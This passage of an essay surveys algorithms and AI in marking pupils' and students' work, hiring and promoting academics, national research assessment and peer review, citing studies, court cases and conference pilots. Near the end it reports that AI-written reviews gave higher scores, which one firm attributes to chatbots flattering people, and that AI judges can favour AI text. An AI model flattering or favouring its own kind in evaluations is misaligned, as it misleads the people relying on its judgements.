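The software performed badly on the answers where it had low confidence, so the rule seems to pick out hard cases. Mistakes it makes with high confidence are a bigger problem, because only the random sample can reveal them. The agency uses that sample to retrain the software during the test period, then rescores all the answers. This can correct a fault that affects many pupils, but a rare fault may never appear in the sample often enough for retraining to correct it.

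Families and school districts can pay for a human rescore and get the money back if the score changes. Dallas's school district requested thousands of rescores, and about a third of those scores went up, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. A third is a large share, but the district presumably chose tests that it thought deserved higher scores, and a second human scorer would have changed some human scores too.

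### LLMs and university work

Universities that try LLMs usually have no such stock of marked answers. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models mark without one, using 761 psychology assignments that three UK universities had already marked for students' degrees. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each marked every assignment out of 100. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best instructions for each model and tested the models on the rest. The table gives the range across the three models.

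| University | Assignments tested | QWK | Rank correlation | Same degree class as human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.58–0.67 | 55–62% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.43–0.46 | 48–57% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.34–0.43 | 34–37% |

Human markers also disagree. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a UK psychology degree in which correlations between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units. By that standard, the models did about as well at Cambridge as some human second markers, and slightly worse at the other two universities than the least consistent human pairs. The comparison is rough because each assignment had only one agreed human mark. Less consistent human marking could explain some of the poor results at Manchester Metropolitan.

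All three models pulled marks towards about 61. On average, work that people had marked below 50 came out 11.6 marks too high, and work they had given a First (70 or more) came out 11.9 marks too low. Some of this would happen with any second marker, since an essay with a very high mark has often had a generous first marker. But at every university the models also used a narrower range of marks than people did, much as LLMs had on the school essays in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*. Telling the models to avoid this did not make them more accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards restored the range but also magnified the individual errors.

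A second LLM would not have caught many of these errors. All three models' marks differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with about 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with human markers. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found the same pattern in programming assignments, where models agreed closely with each other but little with teachers.

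A detailed marking scheme did not help either. It made Gemini's marks less accurate and left the other two models' accuracy about the same. A scheme may help more with short answers. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an earlier study of 60 answers by medical students, in which ChatGPT marked more generously than people until it had a scheme written for the specific question. A scheme for a short answer can list the facts the answer should contain, while an essay scheme tends to use phrases such as "critical insight", which the model has to interpret.

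LLMs also seem to do better in mathematics. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash closely matched human marks on four handwritten maths exams. The researchers checked the few scripts with large discrepancies and found that sometimes the model was right and the human marker had made a clerical error.

Agreement between software and human markers on total marks can hide weaker agreement on individual questions. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared LLM and human marks on two computer science exams, using many combinations of models and instructions. In all 74 runs where the comparison was possible, LLM and human marks correlated more strongly on the total than on the question with the lowest correlation, typically by 0.20 on one exam and 0.12 on the other.

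There is less evidence on whether errors affect some groups of students more than others. Corsi and colleagues compared universities and grade bands, but not students' first languages or ethnic groups. They found that measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks, compared with 11.1% for human marks. (Averaging the models' marks inflates the first figure slightly, but it was at least 32% for each model alone.) Sentence complexity and readability helped predict the models' marks but had no detectable link with the human marks. Writing style varies with language background and schooling, so some students could lose marks for reasons that have little to do with their understanding of psychology.

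### What automation offers, and what it costs

Consistency is the benefit with the clearest evidence. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, between 87% and 99% stayed in the same degree class, depending on the model. A student's mark would therefore depend less on who read the work, or when. But a model repeats its faults just as consistently, whereas two human markers may have different ones.

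Software also saves labour. Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, The Texas Tribune reported. The state had just redesigned its tests to include six to seven times as many written questions, and officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15–20 million a year. Automated scoring may therefore have let Texas test more writing than it could otherwise have afforded.

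Feedback could be the best use of LLMs in assessment, because an LLM can comment on a draft while the student still has time to improve it, and a bad comment does less harm than a bad mark. But these studies compared marks and did not test whether students learned more. The weak agreement on single questions is also a bigger problem for feedback than for total marks, because errors on different questions can partly cancel out in a total but not in the comments.

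One objection is that software does not know the students. *A systematic comparison* suggests that teachers' marks may have differed from the models' partly because teachers gave credit for what a student was trying to do, or for partial understanding. The events of 2020 only partly support this objection. Ofqual trusted teachers to say which students were stronger, but found their grades too generous. Many universities mark exams anonymously to keep personal knowledge out. But a lecturer who stops reading scripts also stops seeing what the class has misunderstood, and measures of agreement between software and human marks do not capture that loss.

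Critics also worry that software narrows what counts as good work. The results on writing style support this concern, and students who learn what a model rewards have a reason to write for it. As more students polish their prose with chatbots, style will become a weaker sign of who understands the subject. Surface features can also influence human markers. In the psychology assignments, a measure of length and density of information was the strongest predictor of human marks too.

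The maths study suggests a more modest use, in which people mark first and software then looks for discrepancies. The lecturer would not see a suggested mark beforehand, so it could not sway them, and the software could catch errors in adding up or recording marks. This would probably work less well for essays, because the models in the psychology study would have flagged a large share of the Firsts.

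## How do algorithms enter the hiring, promotion and assessment of academics?

Software enters the evaluation of academics in three ways. Recruitment systems rank or reject job candidates, publication metrics set thresholds that researchers must meet, and models score research or teaching. People's power to depart from the output varies widely. An employer can usually ignore a recruitment score, but an Italian committee could not waive a publication threshold after 2016.

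### Recruitment software and Mobley v. Workday

Recruitment systems collect applications through a form on the employer's website. Many can also reject applicants based on their answers to fixed questions, such as whether they have a work permit, and some compare each CV with the job advertisement. Candidate Skills Match, a tool from the American software company Workday, extracts the skills from both documents and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch the tool off or ignore its results. For a lectureship, this kind of tool would presumably detect skill in a laboratory technique more easily than the quality of a thesis.

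The description of the tool comes from an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025). Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting one. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 say they submitted hundreds of applications and were rejected nearly every time. Each says they were automatically rejected for at least one job they were qualified for.

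The age claim rests on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants because employers make the decisions. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument in May 2025. Mobley's theory was that the software participates in the decision, which is broader than rejecting people automatically, so an applicant with a "low" match could count as having been denied a recommendation. Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. The claim had to be little more than plausible at that stage, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

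Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reported. The judge allowed the claims, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page. The plaintiffs now want nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November, Workday opposed those classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

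Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those 15,000 people. It also says the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That would weaken the case less than it first seems to, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected everywhere, and we cannot tell from their accounts whether the software changed anyone's chances. Workday also says that the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages and that their expert did not analyse age.

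The evidence on recruitment software comes almost entirely from employers other than universities. Many universities use Workday for their personnel systems, but they can do so without turning on skill matching, and there seems to be no public count of universities that use such tools for academic posts. Employment rules on automated systems would generally cover a university that used such tools this way. Fortnow (2026) writes in *How Will We Judge?* that many companies use AI for a first pass through candidates and some use it for the first interview. Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who has chaired a department, suspects that computer science departments would feel queasy about doing the same.

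He also argues that AI would read statements, papers and recommendation letters more thoroughly than committees do, especially for candidates from universities the committee knows little about. This seems right for an LLM that reads the documents, but a model trained on a department's past choices could easily do the opposite, as GRADE did with applicants from unfamiliar colleges.

### Italy's publication thresholds

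Metrics affect academic careers far more visibly than recruitment software does, and they don't require machine learning. A 2010 Italian law required candidates for associate and full professorships to obtain a national qualification, the Abilitazione Scientifica Nazionale, before competing for a university post.

The first round, in 2012, used three indicators in the sciences: the number of journal articles, the number of citations and the h-index, all adjusted for career length. A researcher has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each. The counts came from commercial databases, one of them owned by the publisher Elsevier. The threshold for each indicator was the median among people who already held the rank, so about half the serving professors would have fallen short on any given indicator. Candidates were expected to beat the median on at least two. In the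 humanities and most social sciences, the indicators were the number of books, the number of articles and chapters, and the number of articles in journals on an approved list, and candidates had to beat only one median.

Five professors in the field, chosen by lot, judged each candidate's work and could deny the qualification to someone with a good count. In the first round, they could also pass a candidate who fell short, if they gave reasons. From 2016, candidates had to meet two of the three thresholds. The committee could still reject candidates who did so, but it could no longer make exceptions for others, such as a researcher with one important book and little else. A 2025 government bill proposed abolishing the national committees. Candidates would instead certify that they met minimum requirements, and universities would then run their own competitions.

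A researcher whose h-index is close to the next value can easily raise it by citing her own work. Suppose her nine most-cited papers have more than 10 citations each and her tenth has 9. Her h-index is 9, and citing the tenth paper once in her next article raises it to 10.

Italian researchers seem to have responded to this incentive. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues (2019), in *Self-citations as strategic response to the use of metrics for career decisions*, followed 886 scientists from 2002 to 2014. After the reform, self-citations rose strongly among those with most to gain, who were assistant and associate professors and people with relatively few citations. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, studied more than 15,000 professors. After allowing for how many papers each had available to cite and who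 the co-authors were, they found a more modest average increase of 9.5% in self-citation rates.

Neither study would detect colleagues who agree to cite each other. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich, 2019) looked for this by measuring the share of a country's citations that come from its own researchers. After the reform, Italy's share rose in a way that other large research countries' shares did not. This is consistent with researchers trading citations, but a national average cannot show whether they did so or had begun to cite more Italian work on its merits. Together, the studies leave little doubt that the thresholds changed how researchers cite, but they provide less evidence about whether the research got worse.

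### The defence of counting, and the reply

Italy adopted thresholds partly because few people trusted the committees, as local competitions had a reputation for favouring insiders. Allesina (2011), in *Measuring Nepotism through Shared Last Names*, compared the surnames of about 61,000 Italian academics with what random hiring would produce. Nine of 28 disciplines, which together employed more than half of the professors, had significantly fewer distinct surnames than expected. Surnames also cluster by region, so local hiring could explain some of this without nepotism. Still, metrics can constrain a committee that wants to appoint a colleague's protégé, because it can always call the work promising but cannot invent 20 articles. They also give an outsider with a strong record evidence to cite.

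The thresholds limited patronage only for applicants who fell below them. Committees could choose freely among the rest, and connections still influenced their decisions. *Connections in scientific committees and applicants' self-selection* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2019) used the system's random selection of committee members to study this effect. Applicants tended to get more favourable evaluations when the draw put a colleague or co-author on their committee.

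Advocates of reforming research assessment object that citation counts measure the wrong thing. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which journal editors and publishers drew up in 2012, asks institutions not to judge articles by the standing of the journal and to state openly their criteria for hiring and promotion. The *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022), a European initiative, asks signatories to rely mainly on peer review and to use numbers only in support. Open criteria only partly prevent patronage, because a committee has more freedom in interpreting "quality" than in interpreting a citation count. Choosing committee members by lot, as Italy already did, may do more to prevent it.

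In practice, reform often means reading a few papers closely. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes European hiring committees that ask each candidate to attach three papers, and use the full publication list only to check that the person has enough experience to carry out their plans. The German and Dutch research funders also judge applicants' records on a few chosen works, and the European Research Council accepts up to ten. Huiberts has seen the three-paper format on every hiring committee she has joined, but in only one or two of the jobs she has applied for. She reports that some committee members still count papers until someone reminds them that the institution has signed DORA.

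AI has given American departments a new reason to copy this, because it makes papers much easier to produce. In a statement that Fortnow quotes in his November 2026 post, a group of theoretical computer science faculty propose that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward. The candidate would choose the three and could add any number of earlier works. The group also proposes that committees test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk or a longer mathematical interview.

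Fortnow thinks departments could reasonably follow this, and asks why it took AI to put quality over quantity. His other observations suggest it will be hard. When he was chair, he asked candidates to upload a single paper, and he is not sure that someone always read it. Recommendation letters used to help show what a candidate had contributed to a joint paper, but many now seem to be AI-generated. If committees start judging people by their disclosures of AI use, authors will write those disclosures to suit the committees.

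A blackboard talk is a good test of understanding, because a candidate who relied on an AI proof without following it will struggle with questions. But a department can invite only a handful of candidates, and the two recommendations Fortnow quotes do not explain how to choose them from several hundred applications. Committees are most tempted to count papers or use software at this stage. The cap also treats candidates unequally for a few years, since someone who published a lot before July 2026 can submit all of it.

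### AI scoring and the Research Excellence Framework

Britain's national research assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), also relies on reading, which takes an enormous amount of time. Panels of experts score articles, books and other outputs from 1\* to 4\*. According to *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text* (2026), 1\* work has national recognition and 4\* work is "world-leading in terms of originality, significance and rigour". The next results will inform about £2 billion of public funding a year, according to REF 2029 (2026). The REF publishes results for departments, not individuals, but universities score their own staff's work in preparation, and such reviews can also influence personnel decisions.

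The funders gave researchers rare access to provisional scores from the 2021 exercise to see whether AI could take over some of the reading. *Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (2022) covers 148,977 journal articles in all 34 subject areas. The models, which predate LLMs like ChatGPT, learned to predict the panel's score from citation counts and other data about each article, its authors and its journal, without reading the article as a panel would.

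At best, the models got 65–72% of scores right, and they did so for only 12,639 articles, less than a tenth of the outputs in the REF. *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (2022), the condensed version of the study, reports that accuracy was highest in medicine, the physical sciences and economics. In most social sciences, mathematics, engineering, the arts and the humanities, the models did little or no better than a program that gives every article the most common score.

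Errors of this size matter most to small departments. If a model scores 30% of articles wrongly, the errors in a department with 500 articles will largely cancel out, but a department with 20 may have six wrong scores that are mostly too high or mostly too low. In most subjects, the predictions could change a small submission's overall score by up to 8%. The correlation between real and predicted total scores for institutions was at least 0.945, partly because a large department has a large total however good its work is. For average scores, the correlations ranged from 0.664 to 0.906.

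The study also tested a shortcut without AI, in which panels read half of a large institution's outputs and count each score twice. In the most predictable subjects, this shifted results more than the AI did. Outsiders cannot easily check how consistent the panels are when they read everything, because the REF does not release scores for individual articles.

That secrecy also limits the newer tests of LLMs. Researchers usually compare an LLM's score for an article with the average score of the department that submitted it. Thelwall (2025) did this for 96,800 articles in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, using ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In most fields, the scores tracked human judgement better than some citation indicators did. But a model could do well on this test by recognising the kind of paper strong departments write, even if it couldn't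 tell a good paper from a weak one in the same department.

LLMs tend to give most articles the same score, much as they bunched students' marks, so the useful output is the ranking. The probabilities behind the model's answer can give a finer ranking. If the model puts 60% on 3\* and 40% on 4\*, the article's weighted score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4, or 3.4, whereas an article with 90% on 3\* and 10% on 4\* gets 3.1. Without the weighting, both would score 3\*. Thelwall found that this method slightly improved the rankings, but that asking the model to state the percentages itself made them substantially worse.

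*Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) reviews this line of research and concludes that the scores are too inaccurate to use, although the rankings are informative. It points out that the models do about as well with the title and abstract as with the whole article, and calls the scores "pattern-based guesses rather than genuine evaluations". This is a strong objection to using the scores for a promotion, because the committee needs to know if the paper's method is sound, and an abstract reports only what its authors think they have shown. Most of this work used small models or models from 2024, and current models may get more out of the full text.

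*REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025), which Research England commissioned from a team at Bristol, found that a large majority of academics opposed using AI for assessment in the next REF. Opposition was strongest in the humanities, while senior university staff were generally more favourable. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) reports that some universities were already using generative AI in their own assessments. In HEPI's *Pause for REFlection*, the research team nonetheless describes broad agreement that AI will play a growing part in the REF.

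The final rules for REF 2029 came out on 11 November 2026. Salmon (2026) reports in *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?* that they forbid panellists to upload submissions to an AI tool or to use AI to generate judgements of quality. According to Roberts (2026) in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, AI may help only with internal administration. Panels in medicine, the life and physical sciences and engineering will still see citation data, as will one social science sub-panel, but the arts and humanities panels will not.

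A ban on panellists using AI still leaves universities to decide how to choose their submissions. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* policy allows generative AI to help with drafting and with modelling possible submissions, but requires people to make every decision on quality and selection. The distinction between modelling and judging quality could be unclear, since a program that forecasts the result of each possible submission may have to rate the work in it.

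Catriona Firth of Research England said in December that the REF was "not the place to experiment", given the money at stake, according to Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026). She left open the possibility of using AI in the exercise after 2029, once the funders had tested it. She thought the main obstacle might be getting researchers and policymakers to accept AI judgements, rather than the models' ability to make them. Richard Watermeyer, who led the Bristol research, and James Wilsdon of the Research on Research Institute expect the present ban to become harder to sustain. It will certainly be hard to police, because a panellist with hundreds of papers to read can consult a chatbot at home and submit a score that looks like any other.

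### The Houston teachers' case

The most instructive case of a model that scores teaching comes from schools. From 2011, the Houston school district in Texas appraised teachers partly on a score from EVAAS, software made by the SAS Institute. The software used pupils' earlier test results to predict their later ones, and attributed the difference between the predicted and actual results to the teacher. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five levels. Teachers placed at a low level could lose their jobs.

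The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court described how little a teacher who doubted a score could do about it. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and did not share it even with the district. The district did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. Correcting one teacher's score could also mean recalculating everyone else's, so the district would not promptly fix even a known mistake.

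The court rejected the claim that the scores were too inaccurate for the district to use at all. It held that a public employer may rely on an imperfect measure as long as the measure is rationally connected to a legitimate aim. But it let the teachers take their due process claim to trial. The US Constitution requires due process before a public body takes away a job that an employee has a right to keep, and teachers who cannot check a score have no fair way to contest it. Tenured staff at public universities have the same protection.

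Head teachers' classroom observations are also unreliable, and a head can hold a grudge, but a teacher can ask what the head saw and bring a colleague who saw something else. The district settled before trial in October 2017. It paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers had no way to verify them.

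## How well do AI systems review research, and how widely are they used?

The REF's rules keep AI out of judgements of research quality. But in autumn 2025 AAAI, the learned society for artificial intelligence, provided an AI review alongside the human ones for every paper that reached full review for its 2026 conference. The conference had drawn more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people. NeurIPS had offered authors an AI checklist assistant in 2024, and ICLR had given reviewers AI feedback in 2025, but no major conference had previously shown AI reviews of live submissions to the people deciding on them.

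### The AAAI-26 pilot

In the system described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), software converted each paper from PDF to text, and an LLM examined both versions in five stages. In each stage, the LLM looked for faults in one aspect of the paper: its story (how it sets up the problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness, or significance compared with earlier work. It could run short programs to test the paper's mathematics and code when assessing evaluations and correctness, and search the web for related publications when assessing significance.

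The model then drafted a review from the findings of all five stages. In a self-critique stage, it checked the draft for unsupported claims, missing details and contradictions with the paper. It then wrote a final version.

The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the output before processing the rest. Another program checked the final reviews for ethical problems, clues to the authors' identities and missing parts, and a person inspected its critical findings. The system produced 22,977 reviews in less than a day, too fast for anyone to compare every review with its paper, so these were checks on the process. A donation from OpenAI covered the cost, which was under $1 per paper.

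The AI review contained no score or recommendation, and it did not replace any human reviewer. Authors and reviewers could see that it came from an AI. The senior committee members who chose which papers went to the second phase could read it together with at least two human reviews.

AAAI then invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The table shows their five largest advantages and the three criteria on which they did worse.

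| Criterion | Difference in mean rating (positive favours AI) |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
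| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

The survey drew 5,834 responses, but answering was voluntary, and people with strong feelings about a review were presumably more likely to respond. Only 2,009 of the responses were about AI reviews, and 575 of those came from authors, so at most about one AI review in 40 was rated by an author. The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying about 65% of the ratings of human reviews and 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because a human reviewer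 could help get their paper rejected and the AI could not.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system without relying on opinions of its reviews. They took copies of papers from the previous year's conference, had an LLM plant a fault in each, and counted how often the system's review pointed it out. The system caught 64% of 783 planted faults, compared with 43% for an LLM prompted once to write a review. It caught 76% of faults in correctness but only 45% of faults in significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53%, so the system found some of these faults but left them out of the final review.

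Real mistakes may be harder to spot than ones an LLM has planted. The test also counted only the mistakes a reviewer caught, so a reviewer that criticised everything would score well, and nitpicking was one of the most common complaints in the survey's written comments. Human reviewers did not take the test, so the 64% figure cannot show whether the AI catches more faults than a conference's committee does.

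### A comparison with paid experts

Paul Bloom, who edits the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, has argued that AI should be compared with the median reviewer, who is tired, overburdened and unpaid. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, test AI against stronger reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts by social scientists and other academics before they are submitted to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive suggestions. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

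The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review all 124 eligible submissions from 2019 to 2026, which had 134 human reviews, under two conditions. In the first, the model got the same instructions as the human reviewers and no outside tools. In the second, it got a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model chose it both times. The AI review won in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, the model's choice changed with the order.

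AI judges can favour text written by other AI models, even ones from different companies, and can overrate reviews that are fluent but generic. King and Worthington therefore rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it when the researchers compared only reviews of similar length. The judge had made its overall choice without seeing the manuscripts, but Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that giving it the full text made almost no difference.

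The most useful check compared the reviews' claims with the manuscripts. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims (5.5%) came out as incorrect for the AI reviews written without tools, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. Style alone therefore can't easily explain why the AI reviews won, since a fluent review can still be wrong about what a paper contains.

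Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing which review came from an AI. They chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge how specific and persuasive a criticism looked but often could not tell whether it was right. Their 30 judgements covered only ten pairs, so they provide less information than judgements of 30 separate pairs would.

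Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects and that very few of the papers were qualitative. He still thinks LLMs are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them on his own drafts before showing a colleague. His objections cast more doubt on extending the result to other fields, especially history or philosophy, than on the result for quantitative social science.

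King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI's comments led to better papers. They also did not test whether AI reviews would help an editor make better decisions. The rapidPeer instructions told reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, so the human experts were not even trying to do that part of a referee's job. (King and Worthington helped to create and run rapidPeer. They disclose this as a conflict of interest, though the result hardly flatters the service's paid reviewers.)

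King and Worthington summarise two other comparisons from 2026, which used manuscripts from journals and reached opposite conclusions. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews came from AI. They rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

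These findings may be consistent, because one study looked at the range of substantive points and the other asked editors about quality. A review can be clear, fair and well organised but miss something that only a clinician would notice. The choice of model and the prompt also matter. AAAI's five-stage system caught 50% more faults than a single prompt did.

### Finding errors and judging worth

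A reviewer tells authors what is wrong with their paper and helps an editor decide whether to publish it. Someone can usually check a reported error. If a reviewer writes that a table contradicts the text, the editor can look at the table. A judgement that the question is unimportant, or that the method will change the field, may take years to confirm.

The evidence that AI reviewers can find errors is much stronger than the evidence that they can judge a paper's worth. In the AAAI survey, the most frequent criticism in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Turner accepts that AI may now help authors improve a paper, but thinks an accountable person should still decide what a field ought to read.

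*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly, using proposals for AI safety research. An LLM wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only 92 pairs of proposals, in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident. A model then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred, a task on which random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

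The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would score 77%. Each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, so the test can barely distinguish most models from chance or from each other.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the same 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question focus too much on how closely each proposal answers it. This would matter to a grant panel because a dull proposal can still answer the call perfectly.

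Ability at other tasks does not seem to carry over to this one. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance here. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people.

People and models seem to agree more often when they rate finished papers. Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, compared ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro with those of experts whom The Unjournal, an open evaluation platform, pays to assess working papers in economics and social science. The model agreed with the experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with each other. But LLMs pulled extreme ratings towards the middle, as they did with school essays and psychology assignments, which is a problem for a journal that accepts one paper in twenty and needs to identify the extremes.

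Human reviewers are not very consistent either. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% figure applies to pairs that were kept in the benchmark because people felt sure of their judgement and saw a large difference.

The best evidence on how consistently people judge papers comes from NeurIPS, which has twice sent a sample of submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%.

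Those figures sound better than they are, because conferences reject most papers and two committees will often agree on a rejection by chance. If each committee accepts a share *a* of papers at random, the expected share of disagreements is

D = 2a(1 − a)

If two committees each accepted about 23% of papers at random, they would disagree on 35% of papers. The 2021 committees' disagreement rate was only about a third lower than that. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

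Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with how often the papers were cited. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that scores did not correlate with later citations among the accepted papers, but did among the rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of worth, but this is some evidence that human reviewers share the AI reviewers' weakness.

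A more consistent AI would not necessarily judge better. A paper that human reviewers reject through bad luck at one conference has a fair chance at the next, but if both conferences used the same model, it might reject the paper twice.

### Use without disclosure

AAAI labelled its AI reviews, but reviewers submit many others without disclosing that AI wrote them. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, analysed the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference and classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. It found some AI involvement in more than half.

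Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI text, but its software did not confuse fully human and fully AI-generated reviews when the company tested it on ICLR reviews from 2022. The figure also cannot show how the reviewers worked. Someone who reads a paper closely, writes rough notes and has an LLM turn them into a review may produce much the same text as someone who did not read the paper.

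ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had classified as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs were to treat this as one sign of a poor review, like excessive brevity, and ICLR says it will drop reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for low quality. This seems fairer than punishing people for using an LLM, but it relies on area chairs having time to tell a sound review from a merely fluent one.

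Hidden AI use can change which papers are accepted. Reviews in which Pangram found more AI text tended to give higher scores. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an average score of about 4.1 from fully human reviews and 4.4 from fully AI-generated ones. Pangram attributes this to chatbots' tendency to flatter people. The averages alone don't prove that explanation, because reviewers who have an LLM write their reviews may also be more lenient, or may have had different papers.

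In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers at ICLR's 2024 conference. They estimated that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews, and that these reviews tended to give higher scores. For papers near the cutoff, an AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by about five percentage points. Even a difference of half a point or less in a paper's average score matters, because a conference of ICLR's size has many papers near the cutoff.

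The practice extends beyond computer science. Nearly 40% of reviews at *Organization Science*, a management journal, now contain some AI-generated text, according to Scalene, a newsletter on peer review. Reviews with 30% to 70% AI text are increasing fastest there, which suggests that reviewers are more often drafting with an LLM than having it write the whole review. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2026 report in *Nature* that more than half of researchers use AI for peer review, often against guidance.

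Undeclared AI use also makes agreement between reviewers harder for an editor to interpret. When two reviewers independently raise the same objection, the editor has good reason to take it seriously. But if both asked the same chatbot, the editor unknowingly counts one opinion twice.

### What journals, funders and conferences allow

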